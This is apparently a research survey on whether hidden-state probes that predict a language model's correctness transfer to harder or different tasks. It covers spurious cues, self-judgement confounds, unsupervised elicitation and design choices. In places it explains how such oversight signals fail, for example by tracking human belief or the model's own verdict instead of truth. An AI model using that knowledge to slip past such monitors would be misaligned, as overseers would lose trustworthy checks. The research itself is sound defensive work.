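Measured from chance, the probe trained on GSM8K recovers 88% of the gap on MATH and 63% on AIME. The probe trained on MATH recovers 87% on AIME. Ranking therefore worsens more when the jump in difficulty is larger, although the probe keeps much of its ranking ability.

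Calibration on AIME is far worse, and a change in the base rate, the share of answers that are correct, could account for much of the error. About 77% of the intermediate answers in the MATH training data were correct. The accuracy, precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report for the AIME-trained probe imply that only about 12% were correct in the AIME test. If only the base rate had changed, answers that scored 0.8 and were correct 80% of the time on MATH should be correct less than 20% of the time on AIME.

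The AIME results are weak evidence, however, because the test has only 30 problems. This model gave 323 intermediate answers to them, but answers to the same problem aren't independent. The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers slightly better than the one trained on earlier AIME problems, probably by chance. Across the study's six models, probes trained on MATH had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.97 on AIME, and the highest value comes from a test of only 25 problems. These AUROCs also pool answers across problems, so differences in difficulty between problems can inflate them.

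### Predicting success before the model answers

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied probes that, like P(IK), predict success from the question alone. They used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, another US mathematics competition. Each problem had a difficulty rating based on students' results, so they could train one probe to predict difficulty for people and another to predict the model's own success rate.

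Difficulty for people was easier to predict. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the students' ratings, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' success rates. The difference was largest for gpt-oss-20b, which has three settings for how much it reasons before answering:

| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | Correlation, difficulty for people | Correlation, model's success rate |
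|---|---|---|---|
| low | 60% | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| medium | 78% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| high | 84% | 0.83 | 0.40 |

As gpt-oss-20b solved more problems, its success became harder to predict, while the probe for human difficulty stayed just as accurate. Noisy labels may explain part of this. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated the model's success rate from only five attempts per problem, and when a model solves most problems, many of them tie at 100%. But they used 50 attempts for two smaller Qwen models, and the correlation with success was still only 0.64, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for human difficulty.

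This suggests one way easy-to-hard transfer could fail for an overseer. If the model tends to fail on the training questions that people also find hard, a probe could fit the labels by reading human difficulty, which is the stronger signal in the hidden state. It would then give scores that are too low on questions that are hard for people but within the model's ability. The AMC probes trained on the model's results did not rely on human difficulty alone, since they predicted failures better than the students' ratings did at every reasoning setting. But their training set covered the same range of difficulty as the test set, so it included examples that separated human difficulty from the model's own.

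Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes on GSM8K and tested them on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, which gives much more reliable figures than AIME. In the table, the share recovered uses chance as the floor:

| Model | Solves, GSM8K | Solves, MATH | AUROC on MATH, trained on MATH | AUROC on MATH, trained on GSM8K | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.8% | 58.3% | 0.844 | 0.796 | 86% |
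| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 85.5% | 76.3% | 0.841 | 0.760 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.5% | 82.7% | 0.846 | 0.794 | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.4% | 91.4% | 0.739 | 0.589 | 37% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 90.0% | 86.6% | 0.845 | 0.662 | 47% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 93.3% | 91.4% | 0.850 | 0.540 | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 94.4% | 92.0% | 0.860 | 0.656 | 43% |

MATH is clearly harder than GSM8K for the three Qwen2.5 models, yet their probes transfer well. For the reasoning models, MATH is about as easy as GSM8K, and in one case slightly easier, but their probes lose more than half of their advantage over chance. Greater difficulty therefore can't explain the loss, and neither can the base rate, which hardly differs between the two sets for these models.

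One possible explanation is that a strong model's rare failures on easy questions have unusual causes, such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer, so training on them does little to help the probe predict failures on competition problems. Transfer from MATH to GSM8K worked better. For six of the seven models, the MATH-trained probe's AUROC on GSM8K came within about 0.05 of the GSM8K-trained probe's or exceeded it. For the seventh, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it dropped to 0.515, close to guessing.

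The good results for the Qwen2.5 models also look weaker against a stricter floor, the number of words in the question. Longer MATH problems tend to be harder, and word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.68 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Against this floor, the share recovered falls from 76% to 43% for the smaller model and from 85% to 69% for the larger one.

The same probes' extreme AUROCs on AIME mean almost nothing, because each depends on how the probe ranked one or two problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved one of the 30 problems, so the AUROC of 1.000 for its GSM8K-trained probe shows only that the probe scored that problem highest. At its most thorough setting, gpt-oss-20b failed on two problems, so the AUROC of 0.214 for its GSM8K-trained probe depends entirely on where those two fell in the ranking. Moving one of them from one end of the ranking to the other would change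 the AUROC by 0.5.

### Whether the results conflict

Hase and colleagues report strong transfer and Kordi and colleagues report weak transfer, but in both studies training helped less as the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. The probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B seem to follow the same pattern, though the evidence from 30 AIME problems is limited. A result for a small increase in difficulty, such as from high school to college questions, is therefore poor evidence about a large one. The questions people most want a confidence score for may be further from the training set than any tested in these experiments, since people could mark all the test questions used here.

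It is harder to say how much of the loss comes from difficulty itself. Moving from GSM8K to MATH also changes the format, from everyday stories with numerical answers to competition problems with mathematical notation. The probes for reasoning models lost much of their accuracy on this move, although the models found the problems barely harder, so the loss may have more to do with format, subject or the shortage of useful failures than with difficulty. Comparing ARC questions by school grade isolates difficulty better, because the subject and format stay the same, and there the loss was small. However, that experiment measured whether a model could choose the right answer, while a confidence classifier has to detect when the model has chosen the wrong one.

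The AMC problems would allow a more direct test, since they all have the same format and are rated for both kinds of difficulty. A researcher could train a probe on the problems students find easy, test it on the ones they find hard, and compare it with output confidence and with a probe trained on hard problems. Reporting AUROC separately for problems with similar model success rates would show whether the probe had learned anything beyond difficulty. None of the studies above ran this test, though stress tests from 2026 examine more closely what probes trained on easy questions have learned.

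## Why transfer fails

A confidence classifier can do well on its training data and badly elsewhere even if nothing went wrong in training. Suppose the hidden state contains a feature t that reflects whether the answer is true and a feature s that is an accidental cue, such as question length. In the training set, each feature is on average one standard deviation higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Within both the correct and the wrong answers, the two features are independent and normally distributed.

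If a classifier scores answers by t + a·s, where a is the weight on the cue, then

AUROC = Φ((1 + a·d) / √(2(1 + a²)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the difference in s between correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. In training, d is 1. On a new task the cue may be uninformative (d = 0) or reversed (d = −1):

| Classifier | Training data | Cue uninformative | Cue reversed |
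|---|---|---|---|
| t alone | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| half weight on s | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| equal weights | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Equal weights rank the training data as well as possible, so logistic regression approaches them as the training set grows. A researcher who compares classifiers on held-out questions from the same source will also prefer equal weights, even though the classifier that uses only t does better on both kinds of new task. More labels of the same kind don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of weights that transfer poorly.

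AUROC falls further when the cue is the stronger feature. If correct answers differ from wrong ones by two standard deviations in s and only one in t, the best classifier for the training data gives s twice the weight of t. Its AUROC is then 0.94 in training, 0.62 where the cue is uninformative and 0.17 where it is reversed.

In real classifiers, s might be the general difficulty of the question, the format of the task, the model's own assessment of its answer, or what people believe. Correctness might also show up differently in the hidden states on different tasks, in which case no stable t exists.

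### General difficulty

A classifier trained on a model's successes and failures might learn only which questions are hard in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design and roughly equal ability. They used one model trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset and another trained on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict P(IK), its own probability of answering a trivia question correctly.

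The two models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions. The informative ones are the 650 test questions that only model A got right and the 826 that only model B got right. The table gives each model's average P(IK) on these two groups:

| Model | Where it alone was right | Where only the other was right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B | 0.477 | 0.409 |

Each model has a higher average score on the group of questions that it gets right. If the scores measured only general difficulty, both averages would be higher on the same group. The differences, 0.055 and 0.068, are small given that each model gets one group right and the other wrong.

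In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues crossed the training. They took each pretrained model and trained one copy on A's record of right and wrong answers and another on B's. If a model's internal state contains private information about what it knows, a classifier for A should work best when it starts from A. The cells show AUROC and then the Brier score:

| | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
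|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.8633 / 0.1491 | 0.8460 / 0.1582 |
| Starting from B | 0.8631 / 0.1497 | 0.8717 / 0.1443 |

Model B predicts its own results better than Model A predicts them, but the two models predict A's results equally well. B may be a slightly better starting point for any such classifier, by about 0.013 in AUROC, and starting from the model whose results are being predicted may add another 0.013. These two effects would cancel out for A's results and add up for B's. Two models are too few to test this explanation, but under any explanation the advantage of self-knowledge is tiny compared with the roughly 0.35 by which all four classifiers beat chance.

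*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a similar test with two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which were trained to predict their own and each other's correctness on exam questions. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, presumably because Qwen more often knew the right answer. Hiding the answer removes that advantage, and that version of the test also gave little sign of privileged self-knowledge.

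A classifier that detects general difficulty should transfer to any new task that is hard for the model in the same way as for everyone else. It fails when the signs of difficulty change. For example, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text classifier fell below chance on simple sums after training on trivia. Their probes on hidden states did much better on the sums, which is the best evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

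Kirin (2026) tried to remove the effect of difficulty altogether in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. He studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token, on computer-generated logic questions. Each lists facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A probe read the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

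On the first set of questions, the probe predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. However, prompt length and the number of proof steps reached 0.686 without access to the model. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and fixed the analysis in advance. On these, token probabilities plus six facts about the question had an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states had 0.683. Combining all of them gave 0.734, an increase of 0.053 over token probabilities plus the six facts (interval −0.006 to 0.109).

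Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. In 73 held-out pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline, so the probe's scores reflected something other than difficulty. That signal was apparently visible in the text, since a simple classifier that counts words in the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of these pairs, and DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to read them, was right in 72%.

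A check that Kirin ran afterwards suggests that all three were picking up signs of haste. In 78% of the pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the correct one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs and in 52% of the rest. The start of a hasty answer may look different from the start of a careful one. That difference is useful on these logic questions, but it is a cue much like s. On GSM8K, timing hardly separated correct answers from wrong ones, and a probe trained there chose correctly in 53% of pairs, with an interval that includes chance. The same test on a sister model gave 57%, also consistent with chance. Kirin trained a new probe each time, so the study doesn't measure transfer, but a probe that had learned to detect haste on the logic questions would find little difference in timing to use on GSM8K.

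### Task format

Hidden states also contain much information about which dataset a question came from. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, meant to require deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation) respectively. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the question identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When the researchers removed whatever the source dataset, number of answer options and response length could linearly explain in the hidden states, the probe's accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance for three types.

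That drop is less informative than it looks because each type of reasoning came from a single dataset. The source and the label are therefore the same variable, and removing one removes the other. The hidden states might still distinguish types of reasoning in a way this experiment can't detect. The label is also unrelated to whether the answer is correct. The experiment does show that a linear probe can identify the source perfectly, and nearly perfectly even between the two datasets that both have four options.

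A confidence classifier trained on a mixture of datasets can do better than chance just by recognising which dataset a question came from, if the model's success rate differs between them. Qwen3-14B answered 73.2% of the deductive set correctly, 93.6% of the inductive set and 91.2% of the abductive set. A classifier that recognised only the source, and gave every answer its source's success rate, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.69 on these 750 questions. Within each source, it would separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On a new source, the confidence it assigned would depend on which of the three sets the questions resembled.

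Format can't explain every failure. A probe trained on a single dataset can't use the source as a cue, yet such probes often transfer worst. Format can't explain every success either. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) held the format fixed. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems, each with premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked it to answer "YES" or "NO" on whether the conclusion follows. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning.

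A linear probe on a model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even though the model replied "YES" every time. The logical structures tested were absent from the probe's training data. Overlap in wording between premises and conclusion gave an AUROC of only 0.759, and the probe still reached about 0.90 on 73 invalid conclusions built from essentially the same words as the valid ones. Neither format nor vocabulary explains the probe's performance, but a new logical structure is a small change compared with a new subject.

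Villuri and colleagues report that when the model wrote its answers freely, ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on hidden states in transfer tests. They also found that rough automatic marking could create an apparent probe signal that survived the usual transfer checks, because the probe had learned a pattern in how the marking rule scored answers.

### The model's own verdict

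A language model usually judges its correct answers to be correct, so a classifier trained on correctness could learn to detect the model's opinion instead. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated the two by comparing correct answers that the model rejects with wrong answers that it endorses. A classifier should score the rejected correct answers higher if it detects correctness, and the endorsed wrong answers higher if it detects the model's opinion.

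Lu tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed the answer. To exclude unsure verdicts, Lu kept a question only if the probability of "yes" was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 for both answers. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of the answer, which came before the request for a verdict.

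Lu built the first classifier from correctness labels alone, using a difference of averages as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did. Lu trained it on one subject and tested it on the conflicting answers in the other. In all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, it tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected. The AUROC for this reversed order ranged from 0.567 to 0.874. These conflicts correspond to the reversed cue in the two-feature example, where a worse-than-chance result means that the classifier gives more weight to the cue than to the truth.

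Lu then tried to isolate each signal. The self-judgement direction compares endorsed with rejected answers separately among the correct and among the wrong ones, and averages the two differences. The correctness direction compares correct with wrong answers in the same way, separately among the endorsed and among the rejected ones. The table shows how well each direction ranks conflicting answers in the other subject by the property it is supposed to measure:

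| Model | Self-judgement, maths to films | Self-judgement, films to maths | Correctness, maths to films | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

Every self-judgement result was above chance and every correctness result was below it. The same was true in all 16 tests on two other datasets, exam questions from MMLU and a two-option version of TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The gap between the two directions remained on mathematics and films after adjusting for the probability and length of the answer.

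However, most of this failure exists before transfer, because for most of these models Lu's method never found a correctness direction that worked when the model disagreed. Even on held-out questions from the subject it was trained on, the direction ranked conflicting answers better than chance in only one of eight cases, Llama on mathematics.

Lu also chose an unusual sample by design, using only confident verdicts on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Lu doesn't claim to measure how common conflicts are in ordinary use. Where the model's opinion matches the truth, a probe that detects that opinion will rank answers well and may transfer well too. It is weak only on confident mistakes and on correct answers that the model doubts. Lu also didn't test classifiers more flexible than a difference of averages, which might separate the two signals better.

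Results from other studies fit this account. Campos and colleagues' probes for wrong verdicts mostly worked on their own benchmark, so the hidden states held information that the verdict lacked, but this information did not carry over to the other benchmark. The account would also help explain why output confidence so often does about as well as a trained probe on new tasks. If the part that transfers is mostly the model's own assessment, output confidence can give a user a similar signal without any labels.

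The logic problems in the study by Villuri and colleagues are a weaker counterexample than they seem. The model's verdict was always "YES", so the probe could not have copied it, but the model preferred "YES" over "NO" more strongly when the conclusion was valid. The strength of this preference alone had an AUROC of 0.887, less than 0.08 below the probe's 0.964. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.008.

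### A direction that no longer fits

These accounts all attribute the failure to learning the wrong thing, but a classifier may also learn the right thing for its training task and fail because correctness has a different form in the hidden states for other datasets or tasks. Stacey and colleagues lean towards this second explanation. They projected Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for trivia answers onto the two dimensions most closely related to correctness in a probe's training data. Good and bad answers partly separated when the training data were also trivia. The separation weakened when the training data came from other datasets and mostly disappeared when they came from a different task.

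Yet linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately could still do well, so the hidden states contained the information, but the previously learned direction did not capture it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had found the same when they moved from trivia to GSM8K.

The two-feature example shows why this evidence is inconclusive. If the cue s reverses on a new task, a newly trained classifier gives s a negative weight and again reaches an AUROC of 0.84, while the relation between t and correctness stays the same. A successful new probe shows that something in the hidden states predicts correctness on the new task, but it may be another accidental cue.

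Training one probe on two tasks together would separate the explanations better. If t is stable and the cue s points in opposite directions on the two tasks, the joint probe learns to give s no weight and has an AUROC of 0.76 on both tasks and on a third. If instead each task has its own feature, which doesn't predict correctness on the other tasks, separate probes reach 0.76 on their own tasks. A joint probe that weights both features equally gets 0.69 on each of the two tasks and 0.50 on a third.

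In practice, transfer is partial. In tests by Stacey and colleagues, Llama's probe for short answers transferred better after training on nine other datasets than after training on one, but it performed much worse than a probe trained on matching data. Lu cites recent work that places truth-related directions on a continuum from broadly shared to specific to one subject. Such a continuum would produce partial transfer.

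A milder change leaves the direction intact and moves only the threshold. Villuri and colleagues found this in their small model, which replied "YES" to everything. The strength of its preference for "YES" ranked the conclusions well, but all the values lay on the "YES" side, about 4.6 standard deviations from the point where the reply would change. Subtracting one number, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Across 90 variations of model and prompt, accuracy closely followed the size of this offset, while ranking quality changed much less.

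These results concern a model's own output, but a wrong constant b in a probe would also spoil calibration without changing the ranking. A new threshold can't fix every case, because the ranking itself sometimes reversed when Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary symbols.

### Prominent features and human belief

Mallen and colleagues warned of a signal that matches the truth on every question people can check, and informed human belief is an obvious candidate. In the two-feature example, this means that s and t are always equal in the training set. All weights with the same sum then give the same scores, so the labels can't be used to choose between them. Which feature the classifier uses will depend on which is easier to find in the hidden states.

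*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines what several methods find when a researcher has labels for an easy task but none for the hard task of interest. Its easy-to-hard probe learned from simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. Two other probes used no labels. They pair each claim followed by a positive reply with the same claim followed by a negative one. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that gives the two versions confident, opposite scores. The other probe uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the pairs vary most.

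They also tested prompting methods such as bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which the model labels some examples, then labels again with its earlier labels included in the prompt. All the methods used Llama models that had not been further trained as assistants, and the model judged each claim without writing out any reasoning. Most of the claims and solutions came from people or other models, so these scores estimate whether a given statement is true, which is slightly different from predicting the model's own success.

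The first experiment added cues to GSM8K. Each prompt showed one correct and one wrong solution to a problem, and the method had to identify the correct one. In one version, the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In a second, one solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation. In a third, one solution was in the past or future tense. The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the unusual punctuation, and within 2 points with the change of tense.

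Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion does the most damage because it is the most prominent of the three features to the model. A more charitable interpretation is that the model reasonably gives the opinion weight because, in ordinary writing, a professor's answer to a school problem is probably right. The opinion is uninformative in this experiment, however, and the same behaviour would be a serious problem for a score meant to detect when experts are wrong.

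The result was starker on the LIAR dataset, which consists of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's output matched political leaning better than factual correctness, as it should. But nearly every method's output still matched political leaning better when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. The only exceptions were ensembles, which combine many probes.

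The second problem was an unbalanced training set. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions among the unlabelled GSM8K examples from 0% to 100%. CCS and PCA did much worse with only correct solutions than with a balanced set. This is expected because both methods first group the hidden states by whether the claim is followed by a positive or a negative reply, then subtract each group's average. If every claim is correct, the positive reply is always the true one, so the subtraction removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two reply words.

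By the same reasoning, a training set with only wrong solutions should do as much harm, but both methods did as well with one as with a balanced set, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The easy-to-hard probe avoided the problem because it never used the unlabelled examples. It would have a similar problem if its labelled questions were so easy that the model got almost all of them right.

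The third experiment tested whether a score stays moderate when a question has no factual answer. Using the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the mathematical solutions and intermediate scores to the value judgements. They measured this with

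relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G stands for the scores on GSM8K, P for those on the political claims, Var for the variance and μ for the mean. The result is near 100% if the political scores cluster tightly around the average mathematical score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the mathematical and political scores have the same average, a value below 60% means that the political scores have more than 80% of the spread of the mathematical ones. A user who saw only the scores could hardly tell that the mathematical questions have right answers and the political ones don't.

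The measure is also low when the two averages are far apart, which also happened. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, explains that some unsupervised methods had learned only to distinguish mathematics from politics. Other methods treated value judgements as ordinary facts, and bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

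Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they trained a single probe on labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones, combining the usual supervised loss with the CCS loss. They hoped that the hard examples would reveal which features matter in the new task, and that the easy labels would rule out features unrelated to truth.

The second remedy was an ensemble of 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the main directions found by PCA. One version weighted the probes by consensus, reversing any probe that disagreed with the rest on more than half of the examples. The other gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy labelled task. Of the ensembles, only those built from PCA directions avoided following political leaning on LIAR. Both remedies helped in some tests, but neither worked reliably across all three problems.

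The evidence against these methods also has gaps. The easy-to-hard probe learned from one very narrow task. Canavan and colleagues say that adding more datasets made little difference in early trials, but they tried this only on the GSM8K problems with added cues. They didn't fine-tune any models, and they concede that mixing arithmetic with political opinions is unrealistic and makes the two sources easy for a method to separate. On the other hand, their added cues were random, as in the middle column of the two-feature table. A feature that tends to disagree with the truth, such as a widespread expert error, would do more harm.

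## Design choices that improve transfer

Broader training data and ensembles of probes each helped in some of the tests described earlier, but not reliably. When a probe fails on a new task, researchers can also change which internal signal it reads, how they grade the training answers, how they fit the probe, and how they use its score.

### Which layer and which tokens

The best-supported advice is to take hidden states from the middle of the model and to average them over the answer. Stacey and colleagues compared options on two sets of short answers (science questions and trivia) and one set of longer biomedical answers. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), where 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible ordering, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B:

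| What the probe reads | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on nine other datasets | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over answer tokens | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Final layer, average over answer tokens | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Middle layer, last answer token | 0.57 | about 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Middle layer, one random answer token | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Middle layer, last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

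On familiar data, the middle layer beats the final layer by only 0.06, and averaging beats the last answer token by 0.01. When the classifier is trained on a different task, these gaps grow to 0.30 and 0.16. A researcher who compared these options on held-out questions from the training set would hardly see a difference.

The layer effect probably arises because the final layer is mainly used to predict the next token, and the typical next token differs between a two-word answer and a news summary. Averaging across tokens may help for a similar reason, since the state at any one token partly reflects which token it is.

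Middle-layer probes usually transfer to new tasks better than final-layer probes. Results vary a lot between random seeds, but the difference is too large for that to explain. Stacey and colleagues tested Llama's probes on the science questions, using five training seeds. The middle-layer probe had an average PRR of 0.29 after training on a different task and 0.51 after training on nine other datasets, compared with −0.02 and 0.08 for the final-layer probe. Middle layers transferred best in five of the six models tested. The exception, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, did better with later layers.

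These choices make a probe less fragile, but they don't make it better than output confidence on short answers. The probes that did worse than output confidence in the earlier tests already used both.

### Raw or compressed signals

A probe can use any of the thousands of numbers in a full hidden state to fit quirks of its training set. Compressing the state to a few numbers removes most of its ability to do so. This may be why internal variance, a three-number summary, transferred better to new answer formats than raw hidden states did in tests by Srey and colleagues, though the ranking of probe inputs varied by model.

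Compression did not help in the other large comparison, by Stacey and colleagues. One method they tested replaces each layer's hidden states with a single number, their distance from a set of training examples. For Llama's short answers, this method had a PRR of 0.35 after training on nine other datasets, and between −0.15 and 0.21 in the three more distant settings. Using the raw middle-layer state gave a higher PRR in all four settings. Whether compression helps therefore seems to depend on what information it keeps.

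### How researchers mark the training answers

A probe learns whatever the marking rule rewards, so a rule that responds to wording or length can teach it a pattern that has little to do with correctness. Stacey and colleagues trained Llama's probes on marks from either AlignScore or GPT-5 acting as a judge. These are the PRRs when GPT-5 also marks the test answers:

| Training marks | Test answers | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Different task |
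|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | short | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | short | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| AlignScore | long, biomedical | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | long, biomedical | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Some of this gain comes from using the same judge for training and testing. When AlignScore marks the short test answers instead, the gain from training on GPT-5's marks falls to 0.04 on a new dataset after training on nine others, and to 0.01 after a change of task.

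GPT-5 and AlignScore measure largely different things when they mark long answers. On the biomedical set, a probe trained on GPT-5's marks and tested against AlignScore's had a PRR of −0.08, even though training and testing used the same dataset. The model sometimes answered these questions with a bare "yes" or "no" and sometimes added an explanation, and the bare answers got low AlignScores. A probe trained on AlignScore's marks could therefore score better by detecting whether an answer included an explanation, which would be of little use on summaries.

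Srey and colleagues also recommend using a language model to judge answers. On three short-answer datasets, probes trained on its judgements had a higher AUROC than those trained on AlignScore or word overlap. They compared these only on familiar data.

### Linear or larger probes

Studies disagree about whether a larger probe transfers worse than a linear one. Srey and colleagues found that small neural networks improved on linear probes for weak inputs in distribution but generally did worse on new datasets. Stacey and colleagues found almost no difference between architectures, except that linear probes were sometimes less robust. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers fit the linear probe:

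| Probe on the middle layer | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Five-layer network | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Linear, fitted by gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, exact solution on main directions only | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The exact solution is the set of weights that minimises the squared error on the training data. These probes have about 4,000 weights but only 1,800 training answers, so the exact solution can fit the marks almost perfectly by using directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. If the states vary more along those directions on a new task, the score changes for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

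Gradient descent approaches the same solution in small steps, and it learns the directions with large variation first. For squared error and a start from zero, the fraction of a direction's weight that it has learned after t steps is

1 − (1 − ηv)^t

where η is the step size and v is the variance of the hidden states along that direction. After 50 steps, a direction with ηv = 0.1 has 99% of its final weight, and one with ηv = 0.001 has 5%. Stopping at that point leaves out most of the fragile directions. The last row of the table fits this explanation, because discarding the low-variance directions before solving exactly restores much of the lost transfer.

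Srey and colleagues fitted their linear probes by a form of gradient descent with early stopping, so their linear baseline was robust. They also trained on one dataset at a time in these tests, whereas the shifted columns in the table come from mixtures of datasets. A larger network has more room to learn the peculiarities of a single dataset, which may be why size hurt performance in one study but not the other. Neither study varied these two factors separately. Until someone does, a linear probe fitted by gradient descent is a reasonable default, since it did about as well as the networks in one study and better in the other.

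### Reading only what controls the answer

An ordinary probe may use any feature that correlates with correct answers, even one the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Causal localisation tries to exclude these unused features. It searches for the part of the hidden state that changes the model's answer when copied from one input to another, and builds the confidence score from that part alone.

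Campos and colleagues applied the method to code, where the model answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a program is correct. It works as follows:

1. Take two programs that the model judges correctly, such as one that passes its tests and one that fails. Call one the base and the other the source.
2. Run the model on each and stop at a chosen layer, just before it answers.
3. Replace part of the base's hidden state with the matching part of the source's, and let the remaining layers run.
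4. Check whether the model now gives the source's answer for the base.

The replacement is

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

where the columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, with (1, 5) for the base and (−2, 3) for the source, and R picked out the first. The new state would be (−2, 5). If that turns a "Yes" into a "No", the first number controls the verdict. Real hidden states have no such labelled slots, so training adjusts R over thousands of pairs until the base takes on the source's answer as often as possible. The language model itself stays frozen.

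Two methods compute a score from these directions. In counterfactual simulation, the program to be scored acts as the source for several stored examples (16 in the code study), and the score is the average probability that the model then gives those examples the same verdict as the program. If the model's internal verdict is firm, it should transfer to most of them. The value probe, which takes less compute, is a logistic regression on the k numbers Rᵀh. It learns to tell "Yes" from "No" on examples that the model judged correctly, and the distance of its output from 0.5 is the score used to predict whether a verdict is right.

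Both scores measure how clearly the model has settled on an answer, so a confident mistake can still get a high score. They are similar to output confidence but are taken from an earlier point in the computation.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) introduced the two scores in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including price comparisons, factual questions and exam questions, and changed each task in two ways. The changes included replacing the dollar sign with another currency, adding typing errors and translating the names in a sentence. Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC on eight of the ten changed tasks, and its average AUROC was about 14% higher than that of earlier methods.

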